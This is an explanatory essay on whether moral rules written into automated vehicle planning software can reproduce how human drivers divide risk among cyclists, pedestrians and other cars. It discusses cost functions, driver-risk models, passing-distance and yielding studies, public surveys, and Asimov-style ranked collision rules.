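# Whether moral rules written into software can capture how human drivers balance risk between road users

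## How driving divides risk, and what a moral rule in software is

An automated vehicle is one that software is driving, with no human steering or braking. Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). But California barred it from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 after its cars kept driving into construction zones, CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Outside the United States, commercial services run mainly in China, with some taxis in Dubai and Abu Dhabi and little beyond trials in Europe, according to the International Energy Agency, cited in Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*. The services still keep to designated areas, an industry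 analyst told the Global Times for *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development*.

Every driver, human or software, affects how much danger the people nearby are in. For example, giving a cyclist more room can mean moving closer to an oncoming car. Human drivers balance these risks by habit and feel, mostly without noticing. For an automated vehicle, engineers have to write the balance into software in advance. Whether moral rules in that software can reproduce what human drivers do is partly an engineering question. It is easily confused with whether they should, which is a question about fairness.

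### Risk in ordinary driving

A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 1.7 metres to spare, and its driver is mostly free to choose how to divide that space between the two sides. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, takes an example from a 2014 patent on lane positioning. An automated vehicle in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To maximise overall safety, it moves away from the truck and towards the small car, presumably because a crash with the small car would do less damage. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, although nobody asked the drivers of small cars to accept the added risk. Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, thinks the behaviour may prove legal but finds it unfair.

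Following distance raises the same difficulty. Suppose a car keeps further back from vehicles that do heavy damage in a crash. Over time, a larger share of its crashes may involve small, cheap cars. If people on low incomes own most of those cars, a setting that engineers chose purely for safety puts those people at extra risk.

Comparing cases like these requires a measure of risk. Harm is how badly a person would be hurt in a collision, on a scale from 0 to 1. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to a given person. In everyday speech, "risk" can also mean the unwanted event, its cause or its probability alone, but formal risk analysis multiplies probability by harm. Goodall gives the example of a nuclear reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, which is an expected loss of one life. On the road, a fairly likely bruise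 can count as the same risk as a very unlikely death, and objecting to that is already an ethical judgement. Risk is measured for each person because the total for the whole street can fall while one person's risk rises.

In an automated vehicle, these choices are made by the planner, the software that compares possible paths and speeds for the next few seconds and picks one, many times a second. Nearly all of its choices are made when no crash is imminent, but each still shifts a little risk from one person to another. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that even simple manoeuvres require judging whether the risk to the vehicle and to others is acceptable, and that accepting and apportioning risk are ethical decisions. It also argues that human drivers will not be able to oversee these decisions.

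Software also changes the scale of the risk. A driver who habitually passes cyclists too closely endangers the cyclists on one person's route, while the same habit in a fleet's software endangers cyclists on every street the fleet uses. Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week earlier in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report. If each ride passed two cyclists, the fleet would perform that manoeuvre a million times a week. A one-in-a-million chance of hitting the cyclist on each pass, too small for any single driver to notice, would then produce about one collision a week.

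### From the trolley problem to everyday risk

The first public arguments about the ethics of automated vehicles were mostly about unavoidable crashes. They were based on the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In that problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the car version, a child runs into the road just before a tunnel. The car cannot stop in time, so its software must either let it hit the child or steer it into the tunnel wall, killing the occupant.

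Goodall grants that such cases are useful. Philosophers can change one detail at a time to find out what people's intuitions depend on. Extreme cases also expose flaws in a proposed policy. For example, if a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, then under a policy of maximising overall safety it would always hit the one with the helmet, because he is more likely to survive. Many people would think it unfair to penalise him for wearing it.

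The trolley problem, though, leaves out most of what a planner has to work with when driving. It allows only two options, while a real car has a range of them. In front of the tunnel, a car could brake and swerve as far as the wall permits, in the hope that the child moves just enough to survive. The trolley problem also fixes the outcomes in advance, while the outcomes of real crashes depend on arbitrary factors such as the age of the person in the car (Goodall cites a finding that a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old). And it assumes perfect knowledge. Goodall describes a car that is 90% confident there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, puts the chance that she will run into the road at 70%, and is 98% certain that its blind spot is clear. A choice between two certain deaths doesn't help to decide whether that car should change lanes.

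The assumptions of the trolley problem are also hard to satisfy together. The crash must be unavoidable, but the car must have enough control to be steered toward one person rather than another. A car with that much control can often avoid the crash, or at least slow down enough that the person inside would survive hitting a wall. Deciding between certain deaths doesn't settle how to compare risks of death. Someone who would sacrifice one person to save two has not said whether a one-in-two chance of one death is better or worse than a one-in-four chance of two deaths, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

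The most common objection, that such dilemmas hardly ever happen, seems weaker. A large enough fleet will eventually meet rare events, and its software will respond to them in some way. Goodall's better reply concerns what people count as an ethical decision. A driver who steers round a jaywalker, at slight danger to herself, takes on risk for somebody to whom she owes no legal duty. She probably does it by reflex and would not remember it as a moral choice. An engineer who has to specify that manoeuvre in code, perhaps years ahead, makes the decision deliberately.

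Earlier work had already begun to move from crashes to risk. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) considers an automated vehicle on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The vehicle can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves only its own occupants. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works only if the bus corrects its course, which is unlikely, and otherwise causes a worse collision than the head-on one. This is still a crash dilemma, but ranking the options requires estimating probabilities, and a planner that can do so on the bridge can use the same arithmetic on a quiet street.

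### Constraints, cost functions and weights

Engineers have two basic ways to specify which manoeuvres a planner should choose. A constraint is a rule that excludes a manoeuvre whatever its benefits, such as "never cross a solid centre line" or "never pass a cyclist with less than 1.5 metres of room". Constraints can also be strictly ranked, as in Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots. A cost function is a formula that adds up the drawbacks of each manoeuvre so that the planner can pick the one with the lowest total. Each drawback has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts relative to the others. Researchers in Munich have built a planner around a cost function that weighs risks to different people.

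Goodall's 2014 paper gives a cost function in what he calls a primitive form:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here X is one possible path, x is one of the outcomes that path could lead to, s(x) is the severity of that outcome, and P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes that path. The planner calculates the sum for every path it evaluates and takes the path with the lowest sum. Goodall considers listing the paths and outcomes and estimating their probabilities the hardest part technically. Defining s(x) is the hardest part morally, because it has to put death, injury and property damage on one scale.

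A Google patent of 2015, which Goodall reproduces in his later paper, shows what that scale might look like. A car waits at a junction behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would improve the view at some danger. The patent lists the bad events that might follow and gives each a magnitude and a probability:

- Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so it adds a penalty of 1.
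- A collision with an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, and adds 2.
- Losing the view from the camera's present position has a magnitude of only 10 but a probability of 10%, and also adds 1.
- Spoiling a right turn that the car had planned has a magnitude of 50 and is certain to happen, so it adds 50.

The four kinds of collision in the full list add up to 6.5. With these figures, the missed turn does far more than the danger of hitting anybody to keep a car that needs to turn right out of the left lane. Goodall warns that the magnitudes are only examples and may never have been used in a real vehicle, so they are not evidence of how Google's cars drove. They do show how much a car's driving can depend on a few numbers. Each magnitude reflects both how bad the event is for the person who suffers it and how much weight the designer gives that person's injury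 against a delay.

Governments already publish such numbers. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended a value of $9.4 million for preventing one death and $13.30 for each hour of travel time saved per person. At those values, preventing one death is worth saving about 707,000 hours of travel time, or about 81 years. A cost function that includes both injury and delay contains an exchange rate of this kind, even if its developers never calculated it.

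A moral rule in software is any constraint, ranking or weight whose setting changes who bears risk and how much, even if it contains no moral vocabulary. A minimum passing distance is a moral rule, and so is the weight on lateral acceleration if it discourages the car from moving out round a cyclist. Some of these settings are explicit, as when designers give every human life the same value. Others, as Goodall notes, could be implicit, as when engineers adjust the magnitudes until the car's driving looks reasonable to them. The moral judgement is then part of their sense of what looks reasonable.

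### A cyclist, a following car and an oncoming car

The following example combines these parts, using invented figures. An automated vehicle carrying one person comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way road while another car, also carrying one person, approaches from the opposite direction. The planner can wait behind the cyclist, pass narrowly within its own lane, or pass wide over the centre line. Hitting the cyclist causes them a harm of 0.5. A crash between the two cars causes each occupant a harm of 0.3. The table gives collisions and risks per million manoeuvres. Each risk is the number of collisions multiplied by the harm.

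| Manoeuvre | Collisions with the cyclist | Collisions with the oncoming car | Time lost | Risk to the cyclist | Risk to each car's occupant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind | 0.1 | 0 | 30 seconds | 0.05 | 0 |
| Pass narrowly | 4 | 0 | none | 2 | 0 |
| Pass wide | 0.5 | 2 | none | 0.25 | 0.6 |

Passing wide instead of narrowly cuts the cyclist's risk to an eighth, but it puts a risk of 0.6 each on the automated vehicle's passenger and the oncoming driver, who would otherwise have had none. The total falls from 2 to 1.45, so someone who looks only at totals will prefer the wide pass. The oncoming driver might not. The passenger at least gets to the destination sooner in return for the danger, while the oncoming driver gets nothing and had no say.

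Waiting is safest for everyone in the table, but it causes a half-minute delay. The example ignores possible traffic build-up and the possibility of someone hitting the waiting car from behind. If the cost function gives no weight to time, the planner always waits. If it gives time a lot of weight, the planner passes, and it passes wide when each person's risk is weighted equally.

Constraints have less obvious effects. A rule against crossing the centre line protects the oncoming car but leaves the planner only two options, waiting or passing the cyclist narrowly. A planner that gives enough weight to time will then choose the narrow pass, which is the worst option for the cyclist. A minimum passing distance rules out the narrow pass but does not reduce the danger to the oncoming driver. With both constraints, the car waits behind the cyclist for as long as cars keep coming the other way.

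### Three meanings of "capture"

Saying that one of these planners "captures" how human drivers balance risk can mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Capturing how drivers balance risk can mean reproducing what they do. Researchers can check this by recording human drivers as they pass cyclists and comparing their speeds and gaps with the planner's. If most drivers on a certain road squeeze past, a planner that squeezes past has captured their behaviour, regardless of what the cyclist thinks.

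Capturing how drivers balance risk can also mean matching what people approve of. The evidence for that comes from asking them, and what they say may differ from how they drive. Someone can sincerely believe that a driver should wait behind a cyclist and still pass one when late for work. There may also be no single view to match, and a planner that follows the average answer could satisfy almost nobody. Goodall cites surveys in which respondents disagreed strongly over how much risk a car's passenger should have to accept to protect pedestrians.

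Finally, it can mean meeting a standard that somebody could justify, especially to the people who bear the risk. Neither recordings nor surveys can establish this on their own. If drivers in some town stop less readily for pedestrians of one ethnic group, software that copies those drivers faithfully will copy the prejudice, and a poll in which most residents approved would not make the practice fair. Goodall quotes a list of questions by Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, that helps show what a justification has to cover. They include how far the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, whether they had any part in the decision, whether they have the relevant information, and whether the decision-maker profits from the danger to others. The wide pass does badly on most of these questions for the oncoming driver, and the narrow pass does worse for the cyclist, who bears all of the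 risk while someone else gains the half-minute. Since reasonable people will weigh such answers differently, the choice of who may set the weights also has to be justified, and a manufacturer with a product to sell is not an obvious choice.

Evidence for one of these meanings can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. If a planner leaves cyclists the same gap as the average driver does, it imitates human driving successfully, but that gap may be too narrow. A planner that waited behind every cyclist would imitate human driving poorly on most roads, but it might do well in a survey. It would also be easy to defend to the cyclist, though perhaps less so to a passenger delayed half a minute by every bicycle.

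## How human drivers divide risk, and how people say it should be divided

A planner can imitate human drivers only if someone has worked out how they drive, and most drivers could not say how much room they leave a parked van, or why. Psychologists have tried to find the rule they follow. In 1938 Gibson and Crooks proposed that a driver perceives a "field of safe travel", made up of the paths the car can take unimpeded. Later theories held that drivers keep risk, or the difficulty of the task, at a steady level. Such a driver would always follow some ideal line, such as the centre of the lane, but real drivers drift and correct only when something bothers them. Näätänen and Summala explained this in 1976 by proposing that drivers do nothing about risk until it passes a personal threshold.

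### A field of danger ahead of the car

Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, turned the threshold idea into something a computer can run. Their model lays two maps over the road ahead. One, the driver's risk field, represents how strongly the driver expects the car to be at each spot within the next few seconds. It is highest close to the car and fades with distance. The other map gives each spot a cost, according to how dangerous it would be to end up there. The model multiplies the maps point by point and adds up the results to get the perceived risk C:

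C = Σ z(x, y) · cost(x, y)

The field z has the following form:

z = a · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

a = p · (s − v·t)²

σ = (m + k·|δ|) · s + c

Here s is the distance along the path the car will take if the driver holds the wheel still, and d is how far a spot lies to one side of that path. The height a falls to zero at the distance the car covers in the look-ahead time t, which came out at 3.5 seconds. At a speed v of 78 km/h, the field reaches about 76 metres ahead. Halving the speed halves that length and cuts the height at the bumper to a quarter, so slowing down reduces C quickly. The width σ starts at a quarter of the car's width and grows with distance and with the steering angle δ. The constant k can differ between the inside and the outside of a bend, which lets the simulated car cut corners as people do. The letters p, m and c are also constants.

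The model accelerates towards a preferred speed as long as C stays below the threshold, rather than making C as small as possible. When C rises above the threshold, the model searches for a steering angle that would bring it back under. If there is one, the model steers just far enough and keeps accelerating. It brakes only when steering is not enough, so where there is a clear lane to move into, it can steer round an obstacle without slowing.

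Kolekar and colleagues compared the model with published studies of human driving in seven situations: bends of different radius, lanes of different width, a car parked partly in the road, rows of cars along one or both edges, following another car, overtaking, and meeting oncoming traffic. The model mostly showed the same trends as human drivers. Both slowed for tight bends and narrow lanes, moved away from danger on one side of the lane, and slowed when there was danger on both sides. With nothing coming the other way, the model moved about half a metre towards the middle of the road, and it moved back when an oncoming car appeared.

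These matches are only in direction, which is an easier test than matching the path a driver takes. The human studies also conflict in places, with one finding that drivers slowed down for oncoming traffic and another finding no significant change. The model also fails in some odd ways. After overtaking, it doesn't return properly to its own lane, because an empty oncoming lane contains no object to avoid. At a junction it would speed up, because it treats the junction only as more open road.

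The cost map matters most for how risk is divided between people, and Kolekar and colleagues largely filled it in by assumption. They gave the car's own lane a cost of 0 and the ground beyond its edge a cost of 500, and they made the oncoming lane four times as costly as a lane used for overtaking. They then used a computer search to find the cost to assign to a car that best reproduced the driving of one volunteer, a 25-year-old man who drove a simulated track ten times normally and ten times fast. To reproduce his faster style, the researchers raised the threshold from 3,000 to 5,200, along with the preferred speed and the rate of acceleration. Every obstacle on the track was an identical saloon car, and there were no pedestrians or cyclists, so we can't learn from the model whether drivers give a cyclist more room than they give a car.

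Even if cyclists were added, the costs would reflect the driver's own sense of danger, not moral weights. Kolekar and colleagues mention, as an illustration, a cost of 4,000 for a car in traffic and 8,000 for a roadside tree. Since a tree has nobody in it, the higher figure makes sense only as a measure of what hitting it would do to the driver. In one of the studies they cite, drivers slowed more for oncoming trucks than for oncoming cars, as they would if they were protecting themselves. C is a single number for one driver's sense of danger, whereas risk, as probability times harm to a given person, has a separate value for everybody on the street. A driver who followed C could leave a wider gap beside a concrete wall than beside a child, unless somebody had given the child a high cost for the child's own sake.

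One driver's threshold for perceived risk can still affect other people. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* simulates two drivers merging, each with a threshold, and changing a driver's threshold makes their behaviour look more aggressive or more cautious. A driver who tolerates more perceived risk may therefore leave the other driver to yield without having weighed that person's safety.

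### Room for cyclists and stopping for pedestrians

For *Drivers overtaking bicyclists* (2007), the psychologist Ian Walker rode a bicycle with a distance sensor through traffic in two English cities to measure how much room drivers gave him. Drivers passed about 8.5 centimetres closer on average when he wore a helmet, and they left more room when he wore a long wig that made him look like a woman from behind. They also passed closer the further he rode from the kerb. Walker suggested that drivers guess from a rider's appearance how that rider will behave, so they may take a helmet as a sign of experience and assume the rider needs less room.

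Olivier and Walter (2013) challenged the helmet result in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*. They reanalysed Walker's data by asking only whether each pass came within one metre, and the association disappeared. Walker and a colleague defended the original finding in 2019. Both sides have a point, since sorting distances into two groups makes a small shift harder to detect, but a shift that rarely brings a car within a metre may not matter much to the cyclist.

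Walker, Garrard and Jowitt (2014), in *The influence of a bicycle commuter's appearance on drivers' overtaking proximities*, tested the guessing theory more directly. The rider wore several outfits, from sports kit to a vest with the words "novice cyclist". Over 5,690 passes, drivers left about the same average distance whether the rider looked like an expert or a novice. Only a vest that mentioned the police and warned of video recording changed that average. Whatever the rider wore, 1 to 2% of drivers passed within half a metre.

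Road layout seems to affect how closely drivers pass cyclists more than the rider's clothes do. In *How much space do drivers provide when passing cyclists?*, Beck, Chong and colleagues (2019) put sensors on the bicycles of 60 people in Melbourne and recorded more than 18,000 passes. About one in 17 was closer than a metre. On roads without parked cars, drivers passed roughly 27 centimetres closer where there was a painted cycle lane than where there was none.

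The choice is simpler at pedestrian crossings, where a driver either stops or doesn't. In *Racial bias in driver yielding behavior at crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) had six trained men, three Black and three white, take turns at a marked crossing without traffic lights in Portland, Oregon. Twice as many cars passed the Black men as the white men before one stopped, and the Black men waited 32% longer. The experiment was small, with 88 crossings at one site.

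Later evidence from Las Vegas is less clear. In *Estimated Car Cost as a Predictor of Driver Yielding Behaviors for Pedestrians*, Coughenour and colleagues (2020) observed 461 cars, of which 28% yielded. Drivers stopped for white pedestrians 31% of the time and for the others 25%. This gap is in the same direction as Portland's but too small to be convincing in a sample of that size. Car price was a better predictor of yielding, with drivers of expensive cars yielding less.

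Drivers who weighed other people's safety would probably give more room or patience to whoever could be hurt more, even at some disadvantage to themselves. Few of these measurements clearly fit that pattern. The wig result might, if drivers assumed that women were less steady riders, but then they were relying on a stereotype. The painted-lane result looks like habit, since drivers keep to their side of a line and the cyclist is just as fragile with or without it. The police vest probably worked because drivers feared being caught. A distance sensor can't show whether the closest passes came from hostility or from not looking. The Portland result is the hardest to excuse. Drivers couldn't tell from a man's race how badly he would be hurt or whether he was about to cross, so the difference points to prejudice, whether or not any particular driver was aware of it.

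### Where people say the car should drive

In principle, surveys avoid the need to guess at motives. In December 2021, Krügel and Uhl ran an online survey in Germany about everyday driving, which they reported in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2022). Each participant saw one picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and could slide the car sideways through 99 positions. Participants were told that a collision was very unlikely but became more likely as the gap shrank. The car could not hit both neighbours at once, and any collision would kill everyone involved. Bars under the neighbours showed the probability of hitting each. The overall probability of a collision was lowest in the middle position and rose more and more steeply towards either side.

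There were 29 situations. The neighbouring cars held between one and five people, and in some pictures a cyclist replaced the car on the right. In some versions participants had to imagine themselves inside the yellow car, and in the others it was empty.

Some invented figures show what the task tests. Suppose the yellow car is empty, the car on its left has five people in it, and the car on its right has one. In the middle, the yellow car has a 10 in a billion chance of hitting each neighbour. If it moves right, the chance of hitting the car with five people falls to 6 in a billion, and the chance of hitting the car with one person rises to 15 in a billion.

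| Position | Chance of hitting the car with five people | Chance of hitting the car with one person | Chance of any collision | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Further right | 6 | 15 | 21 | 45 |

*All figures are per billion encounters.*

Keeping the car in the middle minimizes collisions, but moving it to the right minimizes deaths. The move increases the lone driver's risk by half, and the only reason for it is that the people on the other side are travelling together.

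On average, participants moved towards the emptier car. Krügel and Uhl checked this by comparing mirror-image pictures, with the fuller car on the left in one and on the right in the other, and found a significant difference in every pair. The shift was modest. Using a regression, they estimated that a car with five people in one neighbouring car and one in the other would sit about nine of the 99 positions further from the fuller car than if each neighbour held one person.

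Participants also moved the car less when the fuller neighbour was on the right. When the yellow car was empty, with one person on the left and two, three or five on the right, its average position didn't differ significantly from the middle. Krügel and Uhl suspect that this comes from the emergency lane that German drivers must form between the far-left lane and the others, in which case a driving habit influenced participants' answers about ethics.

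Participants who imagined themselves in the yellow car were safest in the middle, because a collision with either neighbouring vehicle would kill them. Surprisingly, they still moved towards the one with fewer people in it, and by about as much as participants who were only observing.

Krügel and Uhl invited some of the participants back to check whether they had misunderstood the picture, and showed them a problem from the passenger's viewpoint with five people on the left and one on the right. They asked 51 participants to put the car where a collision was least likely for themselves, and the average answer was 49.5, almost exactly the middle. Another 57 chose between two pictures, and 50 chose the correct one. Misunderstanding therefore can't explain much of the result, but indifference still could, because the risk participants accepted was tiny and imaginary. Krügel and Uhl have suggested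 repeating the experiment with participants who lose real money whenever "their" car crashes.

The evidence on cyclists is weaker. Between a cyclist and a car with one person in it, participants gave the cyclist slightly more room, with a p-value of 0.088. If people had no preference, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in eleven. Participants gave a cyclist significantly more room than they gave a lone car driver only when the car on the other side held four or five people. Vulnerability can't explain this, because collisions in the survey were equally deadly for drivers and cyclists. Krügel and Uhl instead justify favoring cyclists on the grounds that they endanger other people less, but the survey did not ask participants for their reasons.

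The sample is representative of Germany only in a limited sense. Of the 4,104 people who took part, Krügel and Uhl kept the 1,807 who correctly answered two control questions about the situation. Answers from people who misread the task would have been hard to interpret, but the excluded participants, more than half the total, may also have thought differently about the ethics. There is slight evidence of this in the survey, which included a well-known puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball that has a tempting wrong answer. In the version with an empty yellow car, people who solved the puzzle left more room for the fuller car. If careful reasoners give more weight to the number of people at risk, a survey that screens for careful reading may overstate how much weight the public gives it.

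Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended the work to eight countries and almost 11,000 people. In every country, the vast majority considered how severe an accident would be as well as how likely it was, and the balance between the two hardly differed across countries. Participants in no country gave cyclists more room than their greater vulnerability would justify, so the faint German preference for cyclists looks more like chance or a local quirk than a general moral view. Eight countries are limited evidence for a "global consensus", and similar national averages can hide a lot of disagreement within each country.

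### Whose car should protect whom

The willingness to share risk contrasts with a much better-known result. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online studies of unavoidable crashes, which Krügel (2024) recounts in his dissertation *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. Participants read about an automated vehicle with one or two people inside and up to 100 pedestrians suddenly in its path. Going straight would kill the pedestrians, and swerving would kill the passengers. The more pedestrians the swerve would save, the more people approved of it. They approved even when they or a relative were in the car, though much less strongly. But they were far less willing to buy a car that might sacrifice them. They preferred other people to own those cars and, for themselves, wanted one that protected its passengers at all costs, a conflict known as the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles.

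Krügel and Uhl concluded from the German survey that the dilemma may lessen when people face risks rather than certain deaths. After the later survey, they reported that it disappears in everyday traffic in all eight countries. They attribute this to people being more willing to accept a risk for someone else's sake than a certain loss. Someone may go into a burning building to rescue a child if there is a fair chance of coming out alive, but refuse if death is certain. This explanation seems plausible, and it is a good reason not to base a planner's everyday weights on survey answers about crashes.

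The German survey alone can't establish that the contrast with the crash studies comes from the difference between risk and certainty, because its participants answered a different kind of question. In the crash studies, the dilemma appeared mainly when people said what they would buy. When asked what was moral, they were willing to sacrifice even themselves, up to a point. The German participants said where the car should drive, but were not asked whether they would buy one that moved closer to danger to protect a stranger. Part of the contrast may therefore come from comparing moral judgements with buying decisions.

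The same caution applies to comparisons between countries. The Moral Machine experiment of 2018, an online game about unavoidable crashes, collected almost 40 million judgements. According to Krügel, most players spared people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. But countries fell into three clusters that differed in how strongly they held these preferences. The preference for the young, for example, was weaker in the eastern cluster. The answers about lane position may be more consistent across countries because everyday risk is easier to agree on, or because the survey didn't specify anyone's age or sex and so left less to disagree about.

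Experiments in virtual reality come a little closer to driving, because participants have to steer. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, had people choose which of two obstacles to hit. The obstacles included humans, animals and objects. A single scale of value described most choices well, but severe time pressure made the choices less consistent. Faulhaber and colleagues (2019), in *Human Decisions in Moral Dilemmas are Largely Described by Utilitarianism*, found that participants mostly spared the larger group.

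These drivers had to steer and had only a few seconds to choose, which is more realistic than responding to a written story. But they faced a certain crash with two possible victims, so they never had to decide how much extra danger to an oncoming driver is acceptable to give a cyclist another half a metre of room. The effect of time pressure matters more here, because if people's choices become erratic when they have to hurry, there may be no stable human balance for software to copy in an emergency, even among people with settled views.

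### From answers to driving

Engineers have begun to treat the survey answers as facts about driving. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) describe a planner that accepts slightly more risk for its own vehicle to reduce the risk to others. They say this is consistent with human driving behaviour, in which people put themselves at risk for the benefit of others. Their only source for that claim is the 2024 journal version of the German survey.

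Nobody in that survey drove, and those who imagined themselves in the yellow car did so as passengers. Participants had as long as they liked to choose a position in a still picture, with no passenger in a hurry and no car behind them. They could not choose to wait, and no position made the journey longer, so the survey did not measure the trade-off between safety and time that decides whether a driver squeezes past a cyclist.

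The pictures also showed participants how many people were in each car, and the main finding is that participants gave more room to the fuller one. On a real road, a driver can rarely count the people in an oncoming car before it passes, so the preference can hardly describe an existing driving habit, even if people hold it sincerely. Connected vehicles could one day exchange passenger numbers, which would let a planner act on the preference.

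The two researchers behind the survey do not expect drivers to behave in line with the participants' answers. They argue that people driving manually will always put their interests at that moment ahead of the principle they would endorse on reflection. They see this as an opportunity, because people could choose a principle in advance and have software carry it out. "Always" is too strong, since some drivers do wait behind cyclists when they are late. But the argument depends on people driving differently from how they say they should, and the engineers who cite the survey have assumed that there is no difference.

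Researchers could test this directly by asking drivers how much room a car should leave a cyclist when another car is approaching, then recording the same drivers on roads where this happens. If their answers predicted the room they left, a survey could replace expensive recordings. If most people recommended more room than they gave, a car's planning software would have to follow either their driving or their advice.

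Many philosophers would object to following the advice too, for reasons set out in Krügel's dissertation. Surveys collect preferences without the arguments for them, and a majority may prefer something racist. Most participants also have little experience of automated vehicles and may change their minds once they have more. Krügel would still ask them, because they are the people on the road and should have a say in which risks are acceptable.

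## Ranked rules modelled on Asimov's laws

Engineers who trust neither recordings of drivers nor surveys can start from a principle and write it into the planner as a rule. The best-known rules of this kind come from science fiction. In "Runaround", a short story of 1942, Isaac Asimov set out three laws for the robots in his fiction:

1. A robot must not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm.
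2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

As written, the laws are strictly ranked, so a lower one counts only when the higher ones are tied or don't apply. The story's plot depends on a looser ranking. Two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium for their failing life-support system, and it doesn't come back. They find it running in a wide circle around the selenium pool and talking as if drunk. Something at the pool could destroy it, and because Speedy cost so much to build, its makers had strengthened the Third Law. The men had also given the order casually, which weakened the Second Law. The danger grows as Speedy gets closer to the pool, so it circles at the distance where the Third Law's push away equals the Second Law's pull forward.

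Asimov gave the two lower laws strengths that vary by degree, so they work like weights in a cost function, and Speedy gets stuck circling where they balance. Under a strict ranking, any order, however casual, would outrank the robot's survival, and Speedy would walk into the danger. The First Law still overrides the other two, so when one of the men walks out into the deadly heat, Speedy stops circling to save him.

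### Three rules for a car

The laws became a proposal for real cars when Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, rewrote them for driving. The two Stanford engineers agreed with Asimov that protecting human life belongs at the top, but they changed what the rules are about:

1. An automated vehicle should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding that would break the first rule.
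3. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding that would break one of the first two rules.

Unlike Asimov's law, which is about harm, these rules are about collisions. To obey a rule about harm, a car would have to predict how badly each person would be hurt. Gerdes and Thornton point out that a laser scanner provides far less information than a driver's eyes and brain. The software sometimes misclassifies objects, and it may not detect a person's posture or which way they are facing. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot calculates two people's chances of survival to several significant figures before deciding whom to save. Gerdes and Thornton expected that ability to be much harder to develop than the automated vehicle itself. A rule about collisions only requires the car to sort objects into three categories and avoid them, which they thought was possible with the sensors of the time.

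The new wording also narrows the car's duties. Under Asimov's First Law, a car that detected a lorry about to hit a pedestrian would have to drive into the lorry's path if that might protect the pedestrian. Under the collision rules, it only has to avoid starting a collision itself. Gerdes and Thornton admit that this leaves a gap, since a car can avoid one collision in a way that makes another unavoidable for the drivers around it. They suggest that communication between vehicles and a careful choice of constraints could close the gap.

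They also accept that the rules will sometimes give a poor result. A car that must choose between slightly injuring a pedestrian and destroying valuable property has to destroy the property, even if the injury would cost society less. They argue that unavoidable collisions should be very rare, and that society might accept some poor outcomes in return for clear rules and the comfort of knowing that cars put human life first.

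This ranking seems fair when the choice is between bruising someone and hitting a parked car. It is less attractive when the choice is between hitting a cyclist and hitting another vehicle, because the other vehicle has people in it. Under these rules, a car that can either brush a cyclist at walking pace or hit an oncoming car head-on at 80 km/h must hit the oncoming car. The rules don't mention the car's own passenger. In the tunnel case from the trolley-problem debate, the wall counts only as an object, so the car drives into it and kills its passenger.

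The list has no counterpart to Asimov's Second Law, on obedience. Gerdes and Thornton note that every automated vehicle they knew of had an emergency switch (a "big red button") that returned control to the driver. Such a switch gives human orders priority over everything else, while Asimov ranked them below human safety. Gerdes and Thornton leave open whether a car that predicts a crash should hand control to somebody who may have been reading a moment earlier.

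### From rules to a steering controller

Gerdes and Thornton wanted rules that software could carry out, and they found that two old positions in ethics already had counterparts in control engineering. Consequentialism, which judges an action by its results, corresponds to a cost function. Deontology, which holds that some actions are required or forbidden whatever their results, corresponds to constraints. Their basic cost function for steering is

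J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the gap between the car's predicted path and its desired path at moment i, and δ is the steering angle. C₁ and C₂ are weights. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from the desired path.

Collisions could be a third item in the sum, with a weight of a million or so. Gerdes and Thornton advise against this because a weight so much larger than the others can make the calculation unstable and produce rapidly changing or extreme commands. They prefer a constraint that allows only paths that hit nobody, even if the car has to steer abruptly to follow one.

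But constraints can conflict, and sometimes no path satisfies them all, though the car must still act. The usual remedy is a slack variable, a number that measures how far a path breaks a constraint. The controller penalizes slack so heavily that it stays at zero whenever some path meets every constraint. When none does, the controller accepts some slack, and the designers can set the penalty highest for pedestrians and cyclists, lower for vehicles and lowest for other objects.

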